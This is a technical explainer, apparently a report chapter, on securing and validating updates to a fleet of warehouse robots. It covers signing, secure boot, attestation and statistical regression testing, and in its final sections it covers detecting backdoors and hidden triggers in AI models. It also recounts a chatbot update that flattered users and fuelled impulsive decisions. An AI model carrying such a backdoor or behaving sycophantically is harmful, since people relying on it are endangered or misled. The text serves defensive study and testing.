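Parts can also be genuine and current but incompatible. In this invented case, the weights in 4.2 give joint movements in degrees, while the weights and code in 4.3 use radians. A robot with the new code and the old weights would treat a movement of 1 degree as 1 radian, about 57 degrees, even though both files had valid signatures. The SUIT draft by Moran and colleagues addresses such cases with a Component Set, a group of parts that the device has to update together. The robot should refuse any update that does not provide a file and digest for every part in the set.

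The rules are similar in all three systems:

| Attack | The Update Framework | Uptane | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying an old version | Version numbers in the signed files can't go down | The same rule, plus a release counter for each image | The manifest's sequence number can't go down |
| Withholding updates | The timestamp file expires quickly | The same rule, and devices need a secure source of time | A manifest can expire, but the delivery system has to notice when new ones stop arriving |
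| Combining incompatible parts | The snapshot lists versions that were current together | The same rule, plus hardware identifiers and a check of dependencies by the Director | One manifest covers every part of a Component Set |

The snapshot ensures that the robot gets a consistent set of files, but not that it installs them all. If the robot loses power after installing the code but before installing the weights, it could still end up with the mismatch. The installer therefore has to switch to all the new parts at once or to none of them.

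### Installing and starting the new software

One way to do this is to split the robot's storage into two partitions. The robot runs from partition A while it writes version 4.3 to partition B, then checks B and restarts from it. If 4.3 crashes or fails to start, the robot can return to A. This safeguard only catches obvious failures, so a robot that starts normally on 4.3 but brakes late will keep running it.

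Weights complicate the use of two partitions because they are large. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each fills 14 gigabytes, so two copies need 28. A manufacturer might save space by keeping a single copy outside both partitions, but a robot that returned to partition A would then run old code with new weights.

Secure boot checks the software each time the robot starts. Permanent code in the processor checks the signature on the bootloader, the bootloader checks the core of the operating system, and the operating system should check the programs it starts. Each stage runs the next only if the check succeeds. If a bootloader verifies and starts the software, the SUIT draft by Moran and colleagues requires it to also check the manifest's signature and confirm that the manifest applies to the device.

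Secure boot's protection ends at the first stage that doesn't check the next one. Some devices verify the operating system but then start their applications from an ordinary folder, where an intruder with administrator control can replace them. Secure boot also checks software only at startup, and a warehouse robot may run for weeks without restarting.

Secure boot often doesn't cover a model's weights, because a program loads them after the operating system has started, so that program should check them. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking a model's signature each time somebody uses it. If the robot's computer can read and hash one gigabyte per second, checking 14 gigabytes of weights adds 14 seconds to startup, which most warehouses could tolerate.

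There is still a short gap between checking the file and loading it. Moran and colleagues describe an attacker who waits until a device has verified a file and then swaps it. The program can avoid this by reading the weights into memory once, computing the digest of that copy and running the robot from it.

### Remote attestation

The operator also needs to know what each robot is running and can't rely on the version number the robot displays. Under Uptane, every computer in a vehicle signs a report with the name, length and digests of its installed image. The report also contains a value that must change with every update cycle, so an attacker can't resend an old report. An intruder with full control of a computer may still be able to use its key to sign a false report.

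Remote attestation makes such lies harder by moving the record into separate hardware, often a chip called a Trusted Platform Module. During the start, each stage sends the chip the digest of the next stage before running it. The chip holds a value, R, that software can add to but not set freely. When a new digest d arrives, the chip computes

R(new) = SHA-256(R(old) followed by d).

The operator's server then sends the robot a random number, and the chip signs R together with that number. The server compares R with the value that approved software would produce. The random number prevents the robot from reusing an old answer.

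If somebody has altered the bootloader, the chip receives the altered bootloader's digest before that bootloader runs. The altered bootloader can then add more digests, but it can't remove its own, and nobody knows a practical way with SHA-256 to find digests that would bring R back to the approved value.

The method records only what the robot loaded, so R does not change if an intruder alters a program that is already running. R covers weights and settings only if the developers wrote the loading program to include them. The operator also needs the correct value of R for every approved combination of hardware and software, or each update will cause false alarms.

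### Why encryption does not prove origin

Encryption hides a file's contents, which helps a publisher keep outsiders from copying its weights or searching its firmware for weaknesses, but it doesn't show who made the file. Moran and colleagues therefore treat authenticity and encryption as separate requirements. Every update needs proof of authenticity, but encryption only has to be available as an option.

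If the publisher and the robots share a secret key, anyone who obtains it can encrypt a file that the robots will accept. Unitree's updater has this flaw. Giving each robot a public key for encryption doesn't solve the problem, because anyone can encrypt a file with a public key.

Some encryption methods let an attacker change an encrypted file without the key. In counter mode, a common method, the computer combines each bit of the file with one bit of a secret stream. Flipping a bit in the encrypted file therefore flips the same bit in the decrypted one. The characters 1 and 3 differ by a single bit (00110001 and 00110011), so an attacker who knows where the settings file stores the top speed could raise it from 1 to 3 metres per second without reading anything else.

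Modern methods add a check value that reveals changes to the file. But the check value is made with a secret key, so it proves only that somebody with the key made the file.

### Stolen, expired and replaced keys

Robots need a safe way to learn about new keys, because an attacker could try to make them trust a false one. Under The Update Framework, each new version of the root file must be signed by as many old root keys as the old file requires and as many new root keys as the new file requires. If the old file requires two signatures and the new one three, the new file needs at least two from the old keys and three from the new keys. A robot that was switched off during several changes downloads every root file it missed, in order, and checks each against the one before.

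This procedure works if attackers have stolen fewer root keys than the required number. If they have stolen enough, the publisher has to replace the keys another way, such as by visiting each robot. In that case, the specification advises assuming that the attackers have already taken over the devices.

An attacker who steals the right keys, even briefly, could publish a file with an extremely high version number, and robots would then reject every later genuine file as old. The Update Framework's *Security* calls this a fast-forward attack. To recover, the publisher replaces the timestamp or snapshot key, and the robots then delete their stored timestamp and snapshot files and accept the lower version numbers.

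Expiry dates limit how long a stolen or forgotten key remains useful, but they can also stop genuine updates. On 29 May 2021 the public key for the ROS and ROS 2 packages expired, and users got errors when they tried to install or update anything. Scott and nuclearsandwich (2021) explain in *Post-mortem* that the team had created the key hurriedly after the break-in at the build farm and had published it with the default lifetime of two years. Somebody on the team noticed the date in advance. The team resolved to review its handling of keys but never did.

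The post-mortem dates the key to 2018, but a two-year lifetime that ended in May 2021 points to 2019.

The team kept the same private key and republished the public key with an expiry date of June 2025. Some systems did not pick up the change. Even the project's own build farm didn't automatically import the new version after the team put it on the disk. The team therefore planned to distribute future keys as ordinary packages, which users' systems would install with their other updates. It also planned a physically secure root key, with separate keys beneath it for different servers, so that replacing a server's key would be less disruptive.

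Scott and nuclearsandwich say that the key's expiry did not affect the security of the packages. However, a fleet in the same position could not have received an urgent fix through the normal route. When a key expires, a robot should refuse new installations but keep running the software it has already verified. For products that will get no more updates, Moran and colleagues advise leaving the expiry time off the last valid firmware.

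### What a valid signature leaves open

Update 4.2 would have passed every check described here. The publisher had signed it, its sequence number was higher than 4.1's, its parts belonged together, and the robots started normally. Remote attestation would have confirmed that they were running the software the publisher had approved, including the unexplained module.

A valid signature shows who approved an update, not that the update is safe. Moran and colleagues point out that an update is by definition a way to run code on a device remotely, and that little defence is possible once an attacker controls the party the device trusts. Uptane explicitly leaves it to other tools to deal with malware inside a trusted package and attacks on the build system. CoSAI says that signing a model does not guarantee its performance or robustness, and tells publishers to test their models as well.

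Much of what determines a robot's behaviour may also be unsigned. The three-file model included the robot's settings, but many robots also read a local file with the owner's adjustments. If the signed file sets a top speed of 1 metre per second and the local file changes it to 2, the robot drives at 2 even though all its signed files pass their checks. The operator can sign the local file with its own key whenever an authorised person edits it. The publisher can also write a hard limit into the signed code, so that the robot ignores any top speed above, for example, 1.2 metres per second.

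Stored state is harder to verify because the robot rewrites it every day. The robot could sign its own maps and memory files with a key held in hardware, which would reveal changes made to the disk while the robot was off. Signing would not catch errors written by the robot's own software. In the earlier example of the misplaced shelf, the robot would have signed the 4.5-centimetre error along with the rest of the map.

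## Comparing the updated robot's behaviour with the old version's

Update 4.3 has the old sensor driver, new weights and a valid signature, but nobody knows yet how a robot will drive with it. To find out, the company has to run versions 4.3 and 4.1 in the same situations and measure the difference. It makes sense to start with quick, safe tests and move on to slower, more realistic ones. The engineers first replay recorded sensor data through both versions, then run both in simulation, and then try them on real robots in a closed-off area. After that, they release the update to a few working robots and finally monitor the whole fleet.

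Some of these steps have been studied more than others. Good statistical methods exist for comparing two robot policies (a policy is the model or program that chooses a robot's movements), and researchers have recently done a lot of work on how language models change between versions. But there seem to be no published results from staged updates to a working robot fleet, so the best-documented examples come from chatbots.

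### Replaying recordings

Robots record camera images, distance readings and their own commands on ordinary working days. An engineer can feed these recordings to both versions and compare the commands that come out:

1. Give both versions the same settings, maps and memory files. Otherwise a difference in stored state will look like an effect of the update.
2. Run 4.1 twice on the same recordings. Any difference between the two runs is noise from timing or from random choices in the model.
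3. Run 4.3 on the recordings and look for differences larger than that noise.
4. Sort these by situation, such as people nearby or a narrow aisle, and have somebody look at the largest ones.

If the robot's speed differs by up to 0.02 metres per second between two runs of version 4.1, a difference of 0.01 between the versions is within normal variation. A difference of 0.3 metres per second when the robot is next to a person is far outside that range and needs an explanation.

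Replaying recordings puts nobody at risk, but the recorded images don't change with the robot's actions. If version 4.3 steers left around a pallet where version 4.1 steered right, the next image still shows the view from the right. Engineers therefore have to use short clips and compare only the first moments after each decision.

Replay could also have missed a fault in the new sensor driver, the most suspect part of update 4.2. Robots usually record distance readings after the driver has processed them, so replaying those readings bypasses the new driver. A driver that delayed every reading by 50 milliseconds would have looked normal. Recording the raw sensor signals as well would help if the replay reproduces their original timing.

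### Simulation and hardware trials

In a simulation, the robot's actions affect what it sees next. Engineers should pair the runs by giving both versions the same warehouse, the same starting point and the same simulated people on the same paths. This makes a difference in the results much less likely to be due to chance. Engineers can compare the versions on several measures, each with its own weakness.

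| Measure | What it compares | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Commands for speed, steering and grip in the same situation | Also picks up many harmless changes |
| Path deviation | The greatest distance between the two versions' paths on the same route | A different path may be just as safe |
| Protective stops | Stops per 100 operating hours | Stops are rare, and a robot that fails to detect people will stop less often |
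| Task success | The share of tasks the robot completes | Treats a near miss and a total failure alike |

Simulations never match reality exactly, so engineers also need trials on real robots. These are slow because somebody has to reset the scene after each one. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, note that researchers typically run only 10 to 60 trials in each setting. That is too few to reliably tell a success rate of 80% from one of 90%. An ordinary test needs about 155 trials of each version to do so with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real drop.

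It is a mistake to run 20 more trials and repeat an ordinary statistical test when the first 20 show no clear result, because each repeat is another chance for luck to produce a false alarm. STEP, a method from Snyder and colleagues, allows for repeated testing from the start. The engineer sets a maximum number of trials and can stop early if the difference is already clear. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier methods.

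STEP counts only success and failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the idea to any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of a task completed or the smoothness of a movement. A robot that completes 90% of every task and one that never moves both have a success rate of zero, so partial credit helps a great deal. Their method, N-SCORE, keeps a running evidence score that starts at 1. To look for harm from an update, the engineers would multiply it after each pair of trials by

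1 + ξ × (old version's result − new version's result),

where ξ is between 0 and 1 and depends only on earlier trials. They stop when the evidence score reaches 20, which keeps the risk of a false alarm at or below 5%. If ξ is 0.5 and the old version completes 80% of each task while the new one completes 50%, each pair multiplies the evidence by 1.15, and it passes 20 after 22 pairs.

On data from more than 4,500 hardware trials and 2,000 simulated ones, N-SCORE needed up to 70% less testing than methods with a fixed number of trials, and up to 50% less than methods that count only success. The study looked for improvements in new policies rather than damage from updates, but the same mathematics applies to damage if the two versions are swapped.

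Measuring a physical quantity can be even quicker if the engineers know what to look for. For example, the 50-millisecond delay makes a robot brake 5 centimetres late. If its stopping point normally varies by about 2 centimetres from run to run, five runs of each version are enough to detect the delay, because 5 centimetres is about four times the difference that chance would typically produce between the two averages.

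### What an unchanged average can hide

Suppose versions 4.1 and 4.3 each pass 180 of 200 test tasks. They may have passed the same 180, or 4.3 may have failed 12 tasks that 4.1 passed and passed 12 that 4.1 failed. If all 12 newly failed tasks require the robot to stop for someone who steps out from behind a shelf, the company should not release 4.3.

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version gets wrong. Here that is 12 out of 180, or 6.7%. As the paper's title suggests, there is no general way to predict which cases will flip, so the engineers have to run them all.

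Comparing the versions task by task also makes a real drop easier to detect. Suppose 4.3 fails 12 tasks that 4.1 passed and passes 3 that 4.1 failed, so that 4.3 passes 171 in total and 4.1 passes 180. In a test that compares only the totals, chance would produce a drop this large about 8% of the time, and most engineers would dismiss it. A paired test uses only the 15 tasks whose results changed. If changes in either direction were equally likely, 12 or more of the 15 would be new failures only 1.8% of the time. If 12 tasks change in each direction, however, neither test detects a drop, and somebody has to read the list of failures.

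A single difference between the two versions' results may be due to chance, because many models act differently when given the same task twice. To account for this, Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested three successive OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) on 900 questions, asking each model every question 50 times. They counted a question as reliably worse only if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall passed a statistical test. When they shuffled the version labels 1,000 times to see how many changes chance would produce, at least 95% of the shuffles produced none.

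In every comparison, the newer model did reliably worse on some questions, even in the six where its average score rose. In those six, it did reliably worse on 4.4% to 8.3% of questions. On hard mathematics problems, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4, but it did reliably better on 17% of the problems and reliably worse on 6%. Xu and Wu cite an earlier study of smaller models, in which asking each question once missed 42% of the reliable changes and wrongly flagged 25% of the unchanged questions.

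The scoring method also mattered. On a test of following instructions, Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict scoring but only 0.04 points below when small differences in format were ignored. A similar gap between a robot's strict and lenient scores might mean that it puts boxes down 2 centimetres outside a marked area, which is serious if the next machine needs them inside it but otherwise trivial.

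These results come from chatbots, and the percentages may not carry over to robots. Fine-tuning can have the same effect. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a small language model on medical questions. On four other kinds of task, 3.56% of its answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so average accuracy rose by only 0.05 percentage points. *VANE* (2026), a study of robot models that adapt while in use, provides some direct evidence for robots. In that study, an update that helped with one task or visual setting could make performance worse in another.

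Engineers can also test for consistency where nobody has defined a correct action. For example, they might dim the lights slightly or change the colour of a worker's jacket, then check that the robot still stops. *Alteron* (2026) applied this approach to programs that classify text. It flagged 16 regressions across 27 comparisons of successive versions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Some new versions were more accurate overall but less consistent.

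### How many robot-hours a staged release needs

A staged release sends the update to a small part of the fleet first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. The first group needs to run long enough for any problem to show. On version 4.1, the robots make 2 protective stops per 100 hours, and the company wants to know whether a new version raises this to 3.

Let λ₀ = 0.02 be the old number of stops per hour and λ₁ = 0.03 the number it wants to detect. If stops are independent, the count over T hours averages λT and typically varies by √(λT). For a 5% risk of a false alarm, the alarm level has to be 1.645 of these variations above the old average. For an 80% chance of detecting the increase, it has to be 0.842 variations below the new average. Both conditions hold when

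T = [(1.645√λ₀ + 0.842√λ₁) / (λ₁ − λ₀)]² ≈ 1,430 hours.

In 1,430 combined hours of operation, the company expects about 29 stops at the old rate and 43 at the new one, and it raises the alarm at 38 or more. Twenty robots working 10 hours a day take about a week to run that many hours. All 400 robots would take about 3.6 hours each.

If the rate is now 3, the robots make about 14 more stops than usual in 1,430 hours of testing, whether 20 robots share those hours or 400. The larger test is riskier for other reasons. It would end before the evening shift and the first nightly map update, so the company might miss a fault that appears only then. If 4.3 damages each robot's map on the first night, the company has to repair 400 maps instead of 20. Going back to the old version also takes time, and each day of delay adds 40 extra stops if every robot has the update, compared with 2 if only the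 small group has it.

Testing an update on a small group of robots first can reveal only large changes. Distinguishing 2.2 stops from 2 takes about 32,000 hours of operation, which would take 20 robots more than five months and the whole fleet eight days. A company might therefore update 20 robots for the first week, then expand to 100, and keep looking for smaller changes after every robot has the update.

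The calculation also assumes that stops are independent, which they often aren't. One badly placed pallet can stop ten robots in an hour. If this clustering doubles the variance of the counts, the test needs twice as many hours, about 2,860.

It is better to compare robots from every site and every hardware type. If a fault affects only the 40 robots with worn sensors, a random group of 20 has roughly one chance in nine of including none of them, and a group chosen from one convenient warehouse could easily miss them all.

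### Two releases that passed their tests

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published frank accounts of changes to their chatbots that release tests failed to catch. Neither case had a malicious cause.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Before release, OpenAI had tested it on standard sets of questions and with a small number of users, and both results looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because the trial users liked the model.

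OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night to limit the damage and started a full rollback on Monday, which took around 24 hours.

The company initially thought that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem in combination. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company also used those ratings in its user trial, so the trial was probably a poor check on a model that had learned to please people. A robot company could make the same mistake by training a policy to finish deliveries faster and then judging the update by delivery times. The robots might pass closer to people, but the evaluation would show only that deliveries were faster.

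OpenAI's staged release was also short, going from a small trial to all users in two days, and the problem became obvious only afterwards. The company said it would treat behaviour problems in a model as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence is a tester's judgement and the numbers look good.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run its Claude models:

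- From 5 August 2025, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a different version of the service. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change to the distribution of traffic on 29 August made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
- On 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers made the models occasionally produce Thai or Chinese characters in English answers. Anthropic reversed it on 2 September.
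- A change to the code that picks each next word exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, which sometimes made the most likely word disappear from consideration. An older workaround had been masking the fault, and engineers removed it because they thought they had fixed the cause.

Anthropic normally runs standard tests, has engineers make spot checks and releases changes to small groups first. According to the company, its tests missed the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The three faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed to have no single cause. Privacy rules limited the engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

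The first fault was small and uneven. A user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to get the same server for follow-up questions, so some people had repeated trouble while most had none. In the invented fleet, 0.8% is about three robots. A random first group of 20 would miss all three 86% of the time, and three extra-cautious robots would barely change the fleet's average.

Anthropic said it would run more sensitive tests, and run them continuously on the systems that serve its users. Continuous testing matters for robots too, because the traffic change that multiplied the first fault did not involve a new version of the model. Testing only before releases would have missed it.

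### Checking every day without constant false alarms

After a release, staff will want to check the number of stops every morning. If the company applies a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm to each day's count, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that any such test, repeated for long enough, will eventually raise a false alarm about a stable model. In Li's (2026) experiment with language models, reported in *Who Drifted*, a common method of repeated testing raised false alarms on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

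A sequential test avoids this. For protective stops, the company can keep a score

W = 1.5^X × e^(−0.01T),

where X is the number of stops since the update and T the number of hours. W is how many times more probable the observed count is at 3 stops per 100 hours than at 2. A result that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939 guarantees that, if the rate is still 2, the chance of W ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The company can therefore check every day, or every minute, and raise the alarm when W reaches 20.

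With 20 robots running a combined 200 hours a day, a normal day with 4 stops multiplies W by 0.69 and a day with 6 stops multiplies it by 1.54. Seven days with 6 stops each take W to 20.7, so the alarm comes after about a week, much as in the fixed test. The advantage over the fixed test is larger when the update is worse than expected. At 6 stops per 100 hours, or 12 a day, W usually passes 20 on the first or second day, so the company doesn't have to wait for the week to end.

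In long-term monitoring, the score W becomes slow to detect new faults. After a month of normal days with 4 stops each, W is about 0.00001, and a new fault would take another month to raise it to 20. A cumulative-sum test solves this by resetting W to 1 whenever it falls below 1, but it will eventually give a false alarm. If the company updates the score once a day and raises the alarm when W reaches 365, false alarms will be at least a year apart on average. Detecting a rise from 2 to 3 would then take about two weeks with twenty robots and usually a day with the full fleet.

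Most methods that guarantee a limit on false alarms are somewhat slower than tests without that guarantee. In *What Changed?* (2026), a sequential test raised no false alarms but took 20% longer to detect a change. *What Changed?* also warns that the guarantee restarts each time somebody resets the monitor after an alarm. A company that wants to limit false alarms over a robot's whole life has to divide the permitted risk among all the restarts.

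A single score for the whole fleet can miss a local problem. In Li's experiment, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline in one of them, while separate monitors for each topic did. A company with ten warehouses could keep a score for each and raise the alarm when any score reaches 200 instead of 20, which keeps the total risk of a false alarm at 5%. Each score then needs about 1.8 times as much evidence to trigger an alarm, and that evidence comes from only a tenth of the robots.

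### Seasons, new sites and worn parts

A sequential test limits false alarms due to chance, but it doesn't identify the cause of a rise in the rate. Extra staff in December, for example, will make robots stop more often whichever version they run. The best protection is to keep some robots on the old version and compare the two groups over the same period.

Suppose 20 robots in a fleet of 400 receive an update and then make 42 stops in a week, a rate of 3 per 100 hours. If the other 380 make 532 stops, a rate of 2, the fleet's total is 574. The updated robots' expected share is 5% of that, or about 29 stops, and their 42 is about 2.5 standard deviations higher, which points to the update. If the other robots instead make 798 stops, the total is 840 and the expected share is exactly 42, which points to a cause affecting the whole fleet, such as the season.

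*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses the same idea to monitor models that predict which borrowers will default. The test takes each month's total number of defaults as given and looks only at which loans they came from, so a general rise or fall can't trigger it. For the warehouse, using the other 380 robots as a reference instead of a known rate increases the time needed only slightly, from 1,430 hours to about 1,500. The comparison works only if both groups do similar work, which is another reason to choose the first robots at random. It also ends once every robot has the update, so the company may want to keep a few on the old version for longer, if that version has no serious security hole.

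A new site has no data from the old version to compare with the update. Its robots may stop often because the floor is shiny or the staff aren't used to them, and if the site joins the fleet in the week of an update, those stops will raise the fleet's average. The company can leave new sites out of the comparison or run both versions there from the start.

Worn parts usually cause a slow rise in stops on particular robots, whereas an update is more likely to cause a jump on the day it arrives. The engineers can check by putting the old version back on a few of the affected robots. If those robots still stop too often, wear and a map that still contains errors, like the one with the misplaced shelf, are both likely causes. The engineers should therefore restore the old map as well, or they may replace a working sensor.

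The update may also have changed how the robot counts stops. If 4.1 records a stop after one second of standing still and 4.3 after half a second, the count will rise even though the robots move exactly as before. Li studied this problem for chatbots, whose answers are often graded by a second language model that may itself change without notice. The solution was to have the current grader regularly re-mark a fixed set of answers that people had already graded. Since the answers never change, any shift in the marks must come from the grader. This method correctly identified an unannounced change of grader in all 60 runs of one experiment, and a switch to stricter grading in 110 of 120 runs of another. A robot company could check its stop counts in the same way, using recordings in which people have marked every stop.

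### Detecting a model change that nobody announced

If a model's weights are on the robot, comparing their digest with the approved one is the simplest way to find out whether they have changed. The operator can't do this if the robot sends its planning tasks to a language model on another company's server, and can only send the model questions and watch for changes in the answers.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect changes in a language model that would cost about 14 cents a year per model with hourly checks. Before a language model produces a word, it assigns a probability to every possible word, and some services report the highest of these. The researchers repeatedly sent the single letter "x" and compared the average logarithms of the reported probabilities over time. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.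 Given one changed and one unchanged model, it gave the changed one the higher score 91.5% of the time.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They asked four providers, but none confirmed a change. Two did not answer, and two said they couldn't share details. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or an altered instruction, and only 23% of the services they could reach on one large platform reported probabilities.

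*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the model's answers. It uses questions for which the model is almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two words. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to make the model always give the same word. If the model hasn't changed and both words are equally likely, three answers will all agree one time in four, but ten will agree only about one time in 500. Asking five such questions three times each separated changed from unchanged models about 90% of the time, for $2.20 a year. The researchers found eight lasting changes in 53 commercial services over 23 days. A provider's public list of changes confirmed one of them.

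A robot faces similar near-ties, such as whether to pass left or right of a pallet in the exact middle of an aisle. The company could keep a few recorded scenes like this and have each robot process them at the charging dock every night. If robots that used to choose left half the time start always choosing right, and nobody has sent an update, the company should find out why. It should still check the files, because an intruder with full control of the robot could fake the answers.

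The test would also react to almost any intended update, and it can't show whether a change is harmful. It might reveal that somebody had altered the weights to add a backdoor, but not what the backdoor does or what sets it off.

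## Searching a model for behaviour hidden behind a trigger

Suppose the new weights in update 4.3 contain the backdoor from the earlier example, and the red crate that triggers it appears in 1 of every 100,000 scenes. The engineers test 4.3 on 3,000 scenes chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them includes the crate is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 3%.

The robot will therefore probably pass every test. Passing would still be informative, because if 4.3 failed in 0.1% of ordinary scenes, it would get through 3,000 without a failure only about 5% of the time. Its ordinary failure rate is therefore probably below 0.1%. But the crate appears in only 0.001% of scenes, a hundredth of that limit.

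The fleet meets far more scenes than the engineers can test. If each robot meets 50 scenes an hour, the 400 robots meet 200,000 a day, and the crate is in about two of them. The engineers would need about 300,000 random tests for a 95% chance of including the crate. Random tests won't find a trigger that never occurs by accident, such as the made-up word in the MuTRAP demonstration.

Engineers can instead look for signs of a backdoor in the model itself. Researchers developed the main methods on image classifiers and language models, and each method needs a different kind of access to the model.

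| Method | What the engineer needs |
|---|---|
| Reconstructing a trigger | The weights, and enough computing power to run the model many times |
| Looking for leaked training data | The weights and the tokenizer |
| Probing internal activations | The weights, and examples of normal and bad behaviour |
| Comparing weights with a parent model | Both sets of weights, and a few clean models fine-tuned from the same parent |

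None of these works on a model that the robot reaches only through another company's server, unless that company runs the search.

### Reconstructing a trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, searches for triggers in models that sort images into categories. For each category, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model choose that category for almost any image. In a clean model, every category needs a fairly large patch. If a tiny patch makes the model label every road sign as a speed limit sign, somebody may have planted a trigger, and the patch probably resembles it.

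This works because an image classifier has a short list of possible answers, whereas a robot's movements don't form a list. A language model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so there are more than 100 trillion possible three-token triggers.

The US intelligence research agency IARPA funded TrojAI, a programme in which teams competed for several years to find backdoors in models they had not seen before. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) calls trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach in the contests, especially on larger models. The approach takes a lot of computing time.

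Clean models often caused false alarms because they had learned misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. A robot model might learn to slow down for anything yellow because most people in its training videos wore yellow vests. Yellow would then act like a trigger even though nobody had planted one. The company should probably fix the shortcut, but it isn't evidence of an attack.

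Some false alarms don't correspond to any real weakness. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) examines the errors of BAIT, a scanner designed to reconstruct the output an attacker wanted. From some starting words, BAIT produced code that scored higher than the attacker's real target but was unrelated to the attack.

A reconstructed image trigger can also be hard to recognise. In a competition that Reese and colleagues describe, 100 people tried to identify triggers from reconstructed pictures, choosing from eight options. With TrojAI's own entry, 92% recognised a clownfish, but only 5% recognised the texture of elephant skin, less than the 12.5% expected from guessing.

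A backdoor may have other triggers besides the one a search finds. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also set off the backdoors it tested. Blocking the red crate as a trigger might therefore leave the robot just as vulnerable to a red box.

### Making the model leak its training data

In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner for language models that makes use of their tendency to memorise training examples. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that models with a backdoor tend to memorise the examples that planted it especially well. The scanner works in three stages:

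1. It gives the model only the markers that normally begin a conversation and records what the model writes. The output often includes pieces of the planted examples.
2. It picks out fragments that keep recurring, since the trigger may be among them.
3. It tests each fragment as a possible trigger. A real one tends to make the output much less random, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

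The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor.

AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026) reports that Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor always produced the same output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. Another six models had a backdoor that made them write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of these six, but not all.

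Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. Even a much lower rate could be a problem, because backdoors are presumably rare. If one published model in 1,000 had a backdoor, and the scanner caught 88% of those but also flagged 5% of clean models, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. An alarm would therefore be a good reason to investigate a model, but not enough to accuse its publisher.

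The scanner also depends on the model leaking something about the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose backdoor responded to people who seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. The experiment didn't test Microsoft's complete scanner, but it suggests that a trigger based on a subject or a manner of speaking is less likely to leak than a fixed phrase. A robot's trigger could be just as general, such as any person carrying something long.

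Microsoft has not tried the scanner on models that process images as well as text, so its accuracy on vision-language-action models is unknown.

### Reading the model's internal activations

As a model runs, it produces intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that reads them and estimates whether a backdoor is active. The probe can run while the robot works, so it might stop a dangerous movement even if nobody found the backdoor beforehand.

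Reese and colleagues describe a simple probe for language models. They averaged the activations from inputs that set off a backdoor, did the same for inputs that didn't, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. The probe scores a new input by how far its activations lie along that direction. At the best point in each model, an input that set off the backdoor scored higher than one that didn't in an average of 93.5% of comparisons.

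The results depended on how the researchers had planted the backdoor. The figure was 99.8% when the harmful output came right after the trigger in the training examples, and 86.5% when it could come anywhere later in the text.

The researchers needed examples with the trigger to build this probe, and a robot company searching for an unknown backdoor doesn't have any. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a more useful result, in which probes trained on general contrasts, without the trigger, gave comparable figures above 99% on models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. But these probes might not work on another family of models, or on a backdoor trained to evade them.

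A probe that detects a trigger doesn't necessarily show how to disable the backdoor. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers planted triggers that made language models switch from English to French or German. They could identify triggered prompts almost perfectly from internal features, but those features did not always control the switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch.

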